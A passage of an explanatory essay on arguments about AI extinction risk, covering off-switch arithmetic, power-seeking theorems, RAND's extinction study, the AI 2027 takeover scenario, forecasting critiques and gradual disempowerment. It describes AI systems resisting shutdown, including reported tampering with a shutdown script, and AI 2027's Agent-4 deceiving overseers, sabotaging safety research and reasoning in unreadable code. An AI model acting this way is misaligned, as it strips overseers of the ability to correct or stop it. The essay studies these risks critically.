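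Several critics have complained about this. In September 2026, after a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, a CNN reporter asked experts how it might do so. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a second doctorate in microbiology, calls the appeal to an unfathomable intelligence "handwaving", which he thinks is acceptable in a debate but not as a basis for law. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had already objected that such claims can't be disproved in their essay on the book, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists the essay among critiques of the book.

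Their complaint applies more to the claim that a superintelligence would win than to the rest of the argument. Researchers can test whether training gives models goals that their makers did not intend, and whether models resist being switched off. If such behaviour became rarer as models grew more capable, the argument's first two steps would look weaker.

### When it pays to resist being switched off

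Simple arithmetic can explain why an agent with a harmless task might resist its operators. Suppose the agent assigns value V to finishing the task and none to anything else. It expects, with probability p, that the operators will switch it off before it finishes. It can disable the switch, but the effort, delay and risk of discovery would reduce the value it expects by c.

If the agent leaves the switch alone, it finishes with probability 1 − p, and the expected value is (1 − p)V. If it disables the switch, it finishes for certain but pays the cost, which leaves V − c. Resisting is better when V − c is greater than (1 − p)V, or, after rearranging, when

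pV > c.

With V = 100, p = 5 per cent and c = 2, leaving the switch alone is worth 95 and disabling it is worth 98, so the agent has reason to disable it even if it does not fear death or resent anyone. In this model, a more capable agent has more reason to disable the switch, because it can usually do so more easily. A stricter operator, who is more willing to use the switch, raises p and so also gives the agent more reason to resist.

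The crucial assumption is that the agent assigns no value to stopping when told to. If it instead assigns this a value S, leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V + pS, and the agent gains by resisting only when p(V − S) > c.

| Value of stopping on request (S) | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 98 | Resists |
| 50 | 97.5 | 98 | Resists, for a small gain |
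| 80 | 99 | 98 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 150 | 102.5 | 98 | Leaves the switch alone, and gains if it can provoke a shutdown |

In this example, raising S above 60 stops the agent resisting by changing its goal, without changing its intelligence. However, choosing S is difficult. If S is above V, the agent does best by getting itself switched off, perhaps by alarming its operators. *Corrigibility* (2015), by Soares and three colleagues, examines the case where S equals V. It found that such an agent has no reason to resist the switch but also no reason to maintain it, so the agent might let the switch break or build other systems that have none.

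A more promising approach is to make the agent unsure whether its task is good. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, analyses a robot that treats a person's decision to switch it off as information. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its plan is worth 100 to people and a 20 per cent chance that the plan is harmful, with a value of −100. Going ahead regardless has an expected value of 60. If a person will stop the plan whenever it is harmful, leaving the off switch working raises the expected value to 80. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain about what people want, or if it thinks the person often judges wrongly.

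All these solutions require developers to give an agent a particular goal, which Yudkowsky and Soares say developers cannot do, so the second step of their argument depends on the first. There is some evidence that training leaves S too low. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models working on maths problems had tampered with a script that was about to switch them off, in some runs even after being told to allow it. Very little was at stake in those tests, so they are weak evidence of whether such a model would harm people to keep running.

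### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the idea that a superintelligence would want power. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argues that people who fear a robot takeover confuse intelligence with dominance. In his view, the two occur together in humans because natural selection produced both in a species whose members competed with one another, and engineers can build intelligence without the desire to dominate. "Don't Fear the Terminator" (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun, similarly argues that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Zador and LeCun were more worried about people using AI as a weapon.

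This is a good reply to Warwick, who thought that the most intelligent beings always rule, and to any story about an ambitious or vengeful machine. *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a Live Science opinion piece from September 2026, similarly argues that people project their own hopes and nightmares onto machines that talk. But the agent in the switch-off example has no drive to dominate, and it resists because resisting helps it finish its task.

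The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point when he debated the article with LeCun and Zador on Facebook in 2019. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will disable anyone who might switch it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. LeCun answered that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards, and that people could correct the goal when the machine misbehaved. The dispute had moved from evolution to engineering, since Russell's robot has S equal to zero and LeCun expected designers to set it higher.

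Later progress in AI has also weakened Pinker's sharp contrast between evolved and designed minds. Language models learn from human writing, which contains plenty of ambition and deceit as well as kindness. A model can pick up these patterns without having evolved, though which ones it keeps depends on the rest of its training.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, has a different doubt about motive. She does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as the wrongness of killing everyone. Bostrom would reply that a system can understand a value without holding it, just as a con artist understands honesty well enough to exploit it. That shows indifference is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares need it to be close to certain.

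Philosophers have also asked how much power an agent with an unknown goal would seek. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose basic desires are chosen at random. He found that such an agent, if rational, would tend towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its desires or keep more options open. He found no general tendency to seek survival, resources or self-improvement, and concluded that his results give at most weak support to Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

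A small example shows why an agent would tend to keep its options open. Suppose it can enter one corridor that leads to a single room or another that leads to three different rooms. If its favourite of the four rooms is random, it will choose the second corridor three times out of four. Staying switched on is like choosing the second corridor, because it leaves more options open. But the result depends on how one counts the rooms, and the goals that training produces are not random.

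David Thorstad examined mathematical versions of this reasoning in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) and argued that they do not establish that AI systems would disempower humanity. Even if some power helps with most goals, it is a much stronger claim that an agent would seek enough power to overthrow everyone else. Almost every student could use more money, for example, but very few rob banks. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that students risk prison, whereas a superintelligence would succeed and lose almost nothing by trying. In the switch-off example, this means assuming that c is tiny, which is the third step of their argument. The philosophers' objection can therefore succeed only if people could still make c large, or if training makes agents unwilling to attempt a takeover.

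The economist Robin Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the argument proves "way too much". If a change in values during training makes AI systems lethal, he wrote, then any descendants whose values differ from ours should be lethal too. Human values have changed greatly over the generations without the young exterminating the old. But each generation inherited almost the same brain, needed the same air and food, and never had overwhelming power over everyone older. Hanson's comparison is a good reason to doubt that different values automatically lead to killing, but it is weak evidence about a mind with no human inheritance.

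### RAND's search for a route to extinction

An AI that tried to kill everyone would still need the means to do so. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, led a 2025 study of that problem, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to refute it. They examined whether AI could cause extinction, defined as the death of every human being, and not whether it would try.

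| Pathway | What the RAND team concluded |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | It would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. |
| Biological pathogens | Extinction is plausible, but only if the AI could also reach the communities that would isolate themselves. |
| Climate change | Ordinary warming would not be enough. A deliberate and far more extreme change to the atmosphere could be. |

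Killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually restore the species. He concludes that causing extinction would be immensely hard and could not happen by accident. An AI system would need to adopt extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed.

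The study is more mixed than its reputation suggests, and two of Vermeer's three pathways remained open. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) reports that the RAND team could not rule out extinction but thought people probably should do so. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone, and that someone might build a system with all four abilities, perhaps unintentionally.

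Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute the first of Vermeer's four requirements. In their account, nobody has to aim at extinction, because it follows from a project that uses up what people need to live. Soares told CNN that if escaped AI systems could reach their goals better by running more computers, and did not care about people, they would by default transform the world into something "we cannot survive". Similarly, a factory owner can wipe out the frogs in a pond without bearing them any ill will. But the owner already has a factory, while a machine would first have to get one, so the RAND team's other three requirements still apply to it.

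In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, objects that the RAND team looked at only three methods, when a superintelligence might use one that nobody has imagined. It also argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, with some nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. A machine that gained control by forcing a surrender could take as long as it liked over what it did next.

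The group is right that disempowerment would be much easier to achieve than extinction, and the RAND team did not study it. But the Dutch example supports only part of the claim. The Dutch surrendered to an invader who already had an army in their country and officials ready to govern it, and they were free again five years later because other countries had kept fighting. To rule permanently, a machine would need an equivalent of that army, and it would have to leave no undefeated allies who could free the people it ruled.

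Some specialists CNN interviewed doubted that software could get that far. Xing said that even after a pathogen has been designed, making it is a delicate process that one mistake can ruin. Xing added that laws and controls on supplies already stop most people from making chemical weapons from published instructions. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet. Thomas Larsen, a forecaster and former MIRI employee, replied that an AI system could trick a person into doing the physical work. This is not far-fetched, since scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, but the deception would have to work repeatedly on people with rare skills and access, without any of them raising the alarm.

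Soares thinks this sort of debate misses the point. He is worried about an AI that "can start from almost nothing" and develop better weapons than any that exist. Nobody, including the RAND team, can assess technology that has not been described. The team's study is therefore most useful as an estimate of how hard it would be to cause extinction by known means, and it will not reassure readers who expect machines to invent new ones.

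### Power, chips and the people who maintain them

An AI system that killed everyone would also lose the people who keep it running. The Live Science article says such a system would depend on electricity, cooling, data centres, specialised chips, networks, technicians and supply chains, and argues that a true superintelligence would see that destroying them was self-defeating. Butler's machines also depended on people to keep them running.

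A machine that still needs people has reason only to delay a takeover. Soares expects people to build their own replacements. He told CNN that humanity will silently cross a point of no return once robots can make power stations, factories and more robots. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how long machines will need people.

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate about when AI could become self-sufficient, between Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and robotics. Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI as one that controls enough mines, factories and robots to maintain itself and multiply if every human died. She thinks such an AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10 per cent within twenty years, gives a median of fifty years,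 and sees a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it will never happen.

Lee argues from experience with simpler machines. About six years before the debate, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and thought they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked and the company has grown, but most places still have none. A humanoid robot also has to be cheap, durable and easy to repair, and engineers have not yet built anything as good as the human hand. Lee adds that much of the knowledge in a chip factory exists only in the heads of its staff. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

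Cotra replies that existing robots are limited more by their control than by their bodies, so they could improve quickly as AI does. She argues that companies will train AI systems on the hidden knowledge of chip workers because it is profitable, and that a capable enough system could also learn by trial and error. She does not rule out a superintelligence skipping robots and designing tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which is close to what Drexler and Joy had feared. Lee has the better evidence about the past, since robots have repeatedly taken longer than their makers expected. But Cotra's forecast depends on AI speeding up robotics, and past delays are a weaker guide to whether that will happen.

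Cotra and Lee both see an intermediate stage in which an AI system makes the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do the manual work. Cotra suggests that thousands of workers might be enough. Lee thinks it would take far more, probably tens of millions, because the work is spread across many places, from mines in Chile to telephone poles. He expects this arrangement to become possible a decade or more before robots can replace the workers. People in that world would be alive but disempowered. Unlike the subjects of Kaczynski's elite, though, the workers could still strike, because the AI would depend on them.

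### Forecasts or prophecies

Many people who accept part of the argument attach a probability to the outcome. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) gave the date as 2030, apparently because it combined Hubinger's figure with the warning from his departing colleague. The article also reports earlier estimates, which differ widely. In 2023 a group of nine forecasters gave a 30.5 per cent chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts put the chance of extinction by AI by the end of this century at 0.38 per cent.

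Vermeer thinks such numbers look more scientific than they are. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said people present them as quantitative forecasts, but "they're better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology, likewise argues that these estimates, unlike almost every other forecast a government uses, do not come from a validated model or method.

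The critics are right about the method, because nobody can check estimates of extinction risk against outcomes the way a weather forecaster can check hundreds of 10 per cent forecasts. The estimates in The Irish Times also concern different events and dates, so part of the spread does not reflect disagreement. But anyone who is sure that the risk is negligible can't check that view either, and governments still have to decide what to do without a reliable number. Vermeer's own findings can inform that decision better than a bare percentage, because readers can dispute them one at a time.

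### Waiting for more evidence

The reviewer in The Argument identifies two premises that Yudkowsky and Soares use throughout but hardly defend. One is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that answers questions and cures diseases without giving it long-term goals. The reviewer expects present methods to lead to systems that are superhuman in some respects but fall well short of a general superintelligence. Leaving the premise about goals undefended is a serious gap, since the whole argument concerns agents. Yet companies are deliberately building agents, because customers will pay for software that completes long tasks alone. Even if a safer system without long-term goals is possible, perhaps nobody will choose to build it.

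The other unstated premise is that there is no point in waiting for clearer warnings. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema by a group of AI researchers, argues that any path to extinction by a rogue AI passes several checkpoints, which people could treat as red flags to reconsider the danger. Yudkowsky answers that if an aeroplane had an even chance of crashing, people would ground it before running more tests. He and Soares think that plenty of red flags have already appeared, and that a system clever enough to be dangerous might avoid raising the last one.

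The aeroplane comparison assumes the disputed estimate of the risk, since a plane with a one in a million chance of crashing is allowed to fly. Whether warnings come in time depends mainly on how fast AI improves. If a laboratory could stumble on superintelligence overnight, it would be too late to act on evidence, but the reviewer considers this the weakest part of the book. There were warnings in 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke out of test environments. This is evidence against the idea that disaster must come without warning, though a company's voluntary pause is much less than the ban proposed in the book.

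Vermeer opposes a halt because the catastrophe is highly uncertain and people care a great deal about the benefits of AI. He would rather reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the most dangerous greenhouse gases and watch for pandemics, since these measures would help against human attackers as well as machines. The reviewer in The Argument doubts that the world will agree to a ban without proof that superintelligence is near and uncontrollable, but considers it outrageous that private companies are trying to build it. The reviewer writes that if Microsoft had a nuclear weapons programme, few people would spend much time wondering whether the company was exaggerating its progress.

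## AI 2027: a takeover story with dates

Yudkowsky and Soares gave no dates for the story of Sable, so nobody can check its timing against real events. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a similar story month by month in *AI 2027*, from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to the end of humanity in 2030. They wanted concrete predictions so that people could see years later who had been right.

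Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Eli Lifland ranks first in a long-running RAND forecasting competition. Thomas Larsen had worked at MIRI, and Romeo Dean was a student at Harvard. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander joined as a part-time volunteer. He rewrote the text to make it livelier, and the authors joke that "the fun parts of the story are his".

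The authors wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than a hundred people. In 2021, before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year for the breakthrough. Their median dates, which they thought as likely to be too early as too late, were somewhat later. Many readers missed the distinction, and the authors added a note about it in November 2025.

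### The plot

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, focuses on AI agents for AI research, and each version helps build the next. In March 2027 its Agent-3 becomes a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task that the best engineer at an AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and superintelligence follows in December.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best system | Speed of progress in algorithms (people alone = 1) |
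|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, improved | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 |

*AI 2027* attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. When algorithms improve ten times as fast, overall progress is only about five times as fast. In March, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as usual because experiments still need chips.

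In the scenario, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power. In mid-2026 its government begins to merge the country's AI projects, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. By the autumn the Chinese project, DeepCent, is two months behind.

Agent-4's training rewarded it for completing tasks and for seeming honest. It ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. It secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain's older models find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research, and probes of its internal activity suggest that it is thinking about deception and takeover. None of this is proof. Someone leaks the story to the New York Times, and a committee of managers and officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

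In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins over Washington by giving excellent advice and trading favours. The American and Chinese systems then persuade their governments to build robot factories and weapons as fast as possible. In 2029 they arrange a peace deal that includes building a joint successor. The deal is nominally between the two governments but really between the two AI systems. A year later the successor wants the land people live on, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones.

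In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, researchers catch it lying, and OpenBrain shuts it down. The company builds new models that reason in readable text, and the government keeps the American lead by giving OpenBrain the computing power of its domestic rivals. The resulting superintelligence obeys its makers. Humanity survives, but a handful of people on the committee hold enormous power, much as in the junta scenario. AI 2027 recommends neither ending. It presents the race ending as more plausible, and the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

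The race ending combines a gradual loss of human control with a deliberate AI takeover. Officials willingly hand over authority for more than two years, but only because the machines deceive them. According to *AI 2027*, people lose their last plausible chance of control in December 2027, well before anyone dies.

### What the ending depends on

Many details could change without affecting the outcome. The committee could vote 7–3, for example, or the spies could steal a different model. But the race ending requires four things to happen.

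AI 2027's scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The paper largely extends existing trends to the end of 2026 and describes everything after that as much less certain. During 2027, its AI systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything. The paper says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. If it took five years instead of one, governments and safety researchers would have far more time to react.

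The takeover also depends on people failing to detect the systems' goals, or at least failing to prove them. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written text, which people can monitor. In the scenario, OpenBrain replaces this text with "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read and that could carry more than a thousand times as much information. AI 2027 acknowledges that if AI systems still reason in mostly faithful English when they automate research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic". Companies could choose to avoid neuralese, though those that expected to gain from it would be tempted to use it.

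The takeover in AI 2027 depends on competition preventing a pause in AI development. OpenBrain's managers argue that stopping would hand the lead to China, which is plausible if China is two months behind but less so if it is a year behind. AI 2027 also gives OpenBrain a reason besides fear to continue. When China later offers major concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning.

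Finally, software has to acquire industrial and military power. By the end of 2028, the robot factories are producing a million robots a month, and the robot economy can double in about a year, compared with around twenty years for today's economy. AI 2027 points out that countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks in the Second World War, and that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory buys its steel, chips and machine tools, so the comparison leaves out most of what a self-sufficient robot economy would have to make. Timothy B. Lee's median estimate for an AI that can manage without people was fifty years, rather than the roughly three years in the race ending.

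### How the dates have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment by AI Futures Project (2026), put progress on quantitative measures at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would arrive after 35 months, in March 2028, and at 75 per cent, after 31 months, in November 2027.

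| Prediction for 2026 | The authors' verdict in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over much of the coding at AI companies | Very close |
| China merges its AI projects and commits fully to AI | Apparently has not happened |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | About right, at roughly seven months |
| The leading company is secure against criminal hackers and insiders | Probably not, because companies are not yet secure against AI agents |
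| The public sees AI as a major issue | The biggest error, though they now doubt the survey they used |

On the blog Second Thoughts, a member of the AI 2027 project said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario's forecast. People who dismissed the whole scenario as fantasy in April 2025 underestimated how much of its first eighteen months would roughly come true.

These grades cover only the period in which the authors were mostly extending trends, before AI research was supposed to accelerate itself. The predictions about the intelligence explosion, the hidden goals and the robot factories remain untested. But the failed prediction about China is relevant to the race, because a government that has not fully committed puts less pressure on OpenBrain's real counterparts.

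The weakest measurement is of how much AI speeds up programmers, the starting point for any claim that AI research accelerates itself. In July 2025 METR reported an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools. The AI Futures Project conceded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. Estimates for 2026 still range from 1.04 to 4 times normal speed. The low figure comes from a later METR study, which METR considers biased downwards, and the high figure from Anthropic's survey of its own employees.

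Kokotajlo's median estimate of the speed-up that AI gives programmers is 2. He assumes that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that AI will have automated coding once programmers work twenty times as fast as normal. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so coding would be automated in the spring of 2028. The same method gives the spring of 2030 if the true speed-up is 1.04, and the autumn of 2027 if it is 4. The disputed measurement moves the date by about two and a half years, provided that the doubling continues.

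AI 2027's authors have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. Around the end of 2025, they put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cited The Guardian. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus celebrated in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people, was not coming in 2027, and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably would not come this decade.

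That agreement did not last. In April 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. He has since given superintelligence about an even chance of arriving by 2029, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. The project shortened its forecasts again after a new METR report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks this change is in the right direction but goes too far. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people now expect full superintelligence that year. Marcus could still be right about 2027, but he was too quick to call the question settled.

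Since August, the project's forecasts have also assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down.

### The fault in the timeline model

The most detailed criticism of the original forecast came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast relied heavily on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one version of the forecast's model, each doubling of this horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

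If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

| Growth in the time horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10 per cent less |
|---|---|---|
| About a thousandfold (10 doublings) | 40 months | 26 months |
| About a millionfold (20 doublings) | 80 months | 35 months |
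| About a billionfold (30 doublings) | 120 months | 38 months |
| Infinite | Never | 40 months |

In the right-hand column, making the target a million times harder adds only a year. A model of this kind predicts a superhuman coder within a few years almost regardless of how good AI is today or how good such a coder must be, because the prediction depends almost entirely on the assumption that the intervals shrink. Titotal also found that the curves fit past data poorly, and that a graph the authors had publicised did not come from their model.

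Lifland accepted several of the criticisms, and in July 2025 the authors published changes that pushed the median back by a year and a half. They later replaced the graph, but they defended the idea of acceleration. An AI system that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so if such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than steady doubling would allow. This is a reasonable argument that growth will eventually accelerate, but it does not show that the acceleration had begun or how strong it would be.

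Lifland now says that he was right not to trust the model fully. It forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030, which he thinks looks more accurate. The project has since added forecasts based on programmers' speed and company revenue, and all three methods give similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards the answers they already held.

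### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the main rival account, *AI as Normal Technology*, in the same month as *AI 2027*. They think that AI will change the world over decades, about as much as electricity or the internet did, and that people can remain in control of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor start with diffusion, the spread of a technology through the economy. Researchers first invent a method, companies then turn it into products, and users slowly reorganise their work around it. Factories needed about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the staff. The need for safety slows diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in a hospital. Antena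 3 quotes Malcolm Murray, who works on AI risk management, as similarly saying that the "enormous inertia" of the real world will delay complete social change.

Kokotajlo and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that new technology spreads slowly, at least for the early part of their story. In 2027, AI systems improve AI systems inside one company, so the acceleration doesn't depend on hospitals or other outside institutions adopting them. The objection is much stronger against 2028, when robot factories spread across two countries within months.

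In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam tries to counter the argument about the early stage with data on how OpenAI and Google employees use AI. He finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. At an 80 per cent success rate, the length of tasks AI could handle at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* predicted. This evidence is useful because AI companies have strong reasons to adopt their own tools quickly. But the trend covers only a few months, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail.

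Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, defining power as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that people rule the earth because of their technology rather than their brains, and that AI is another technology that adds to human power. The genius in Warwick's Thames example had capability but no power. In *AI 2027*, officials give the machines their power, so the scenario differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's account mainly over whether institutions would do this.

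Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to be careful. Companies already limit what software may access, keep audit records, and build in circuit breakers that stop a faulty system. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They also think markets and regulators punish recklessness, as in self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo survived while Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents. However, a car crash is public and the firm responsible is penalised for it, whereas OpenBrain's mistake stays inside the company for months and would harm everyone. The AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading companies are not yet secure against AI agents also suggests that ordinary controls lag behind the systems they are meant to contain.

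In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI far more capable than today's, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agree that it may not arrive this decade, that alignment is unsolved, and that AI systems should not make important decisions or control critical systems. They want more transparency, government experts who can follow what AI companies are doing, and monitoring for any secret intelligence explosion. They still disagree, mainly about whether strong AGI is near, but the measures they support would make sense either way.

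### Why a detailed story feels likely

Adding detail to a story can make it seem more probable, but can't make it more probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. About 85 per cent of respondents thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

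Tversky and Kahneman found the same error among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent and the first group's was 0.14 per cent, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break could come about. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause.

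*AI 2027* gives a cause for almost every event. The theft of Agent-2 keeps DeepCent close behind, which explains the committee's vote, which in turn allows Agent-4 to build its successor. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledges that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says that working through the details has value even if the particular story is unlikely.

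Marcus calls the scenario "a work of fiction" with a very small chance of coming true exactly as written. That is true of any detailed scenario, including one in which everything goes well, which limits what he can conclude from it. According to Sözcü, Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe on the present course at about 70 per cent, an estimate that covers every route to catastrophe, not just this one. A reader can therefore reject the plot and still accept the estimate, though the plot is not evidence for it.

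### Carlsmith's multiplication, and the reply

Carlsmith's 2021 estimate avoids this trap by putting a number on each of its six premises.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises hold | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070 people can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform people at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
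| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They go on to disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

His increase to more than 10 per cent in 2022 does not require a dramatic change of mind, because raising only the two 40 per cent premises to 57 per cent each would double the total.

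Yudkowsky has argued that such calculations tend to come out too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast by the journalist Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee. At 50 per cent each, Trump's chance was about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination. People who make such lists may forget that a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start. They also avoid numbers close to 100 per cent. If the right probability for each of six premises is 95 per cent, the combined probability is 74 per cent, but someone who cautiously writes 80 per cent each time gets 26 per cent. The list may also leave out other routes to the same result.

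The reply identifies real risks, but one famous failure does not show that every long chain is wrong, and many candidates who face six hurdles do lose. Critics who think a particular estimate is too low still have to explain why. Carlsmith tried to avoid the first mistake by estimating each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, though nobody can be sure they have done this properly in their head. The third mistake could matter for him, because his premises describe misaligned systems that seek power, and a gradual handover of decisions might disempower people without any such systems.

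Several reviewers assigned their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises and multiplied them, but their results differed widely. Soares arrived at more than 77 per cent, Kokotajlo at about 65 per cent, and the philosopher David Thorstad at 0.00002 per cent.

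## Gradual disempowerment: losing control without a revolt

In *AI 2027*, people lose control because machines deceive them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose control without deceit, revolt or a sudden jump in what machines can do. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well mainly because they needed people's work, attention and consent. If AI systems come to supply these things, these institutions can carry on without people and have less reason to look after them.

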